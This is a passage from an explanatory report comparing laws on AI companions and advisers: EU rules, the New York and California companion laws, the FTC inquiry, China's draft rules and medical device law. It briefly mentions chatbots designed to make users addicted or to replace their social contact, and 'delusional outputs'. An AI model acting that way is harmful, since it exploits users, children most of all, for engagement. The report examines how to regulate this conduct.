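The European Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend consumer law to cover addictive design. It will create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices.

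In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. For users known to be minors, California requires these reminders at least every three hours, along with a suggestion to take a break. An earlier version of California's bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that encourage more engagement, but legislators removed this.

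The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion-like chatbots and how they test and monitor the chatbots for harm, especially to children. The companies must answer, but the inquiry does not itself require them to change anything.

The commission can separately sue companies for deceiving consumers, which could give published aims some legal force. A company that promised to optimise for user benefit but knowingly rewarded wasted time might face such a claim. Nusca notes that US states also wrote to Meta, Microsoft, Google, Apple and others in December 2025 to warn that "delusional outputs" from chatbots could break the law.

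China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing a service to replace users' social contact or make them addicted. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, assess their emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene in extreme cases.

| Measure | Does it cover an ordinary adviser? | Does it require measuring outcomes? |
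|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's manipulation ban | Yes, in any field, if the harm is significant | No |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Depends on the final text | No duty until adopted |
| New York and California companion laws | Not a pest adviser; possibly a general assistant that people confide in | No, though California will require yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Only the seven companies' companion-like chatbots | No, but it asks how they monitor harm |
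| China's draft rules | Only if it imitates a person and interacts emotionally | Partly: emotions and dependence, but not whether advice worked |

Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show that inserting breaks could reduce use and increase benefit when content is very moreish, but may make little difference when it is not. This gives a rationale for break reminders, which OpenAI introduced for long sessions in August 2025. A reminder gives users a chance to reflect and leave, but it does not help a farmer who reads one short, friendly answer with the wrong dose.

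Medical device law comes closer to what an adviser needs. In the European Union, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients generally counts as a medical device, and the manufacturer has to keep collecting evidence about its safety and performance after it goes on sale. The measures in the table place no such duty on an organisation whose assistant helps people with crops, debts or relationships, so the organisation or its funder has to insist on measuring results.
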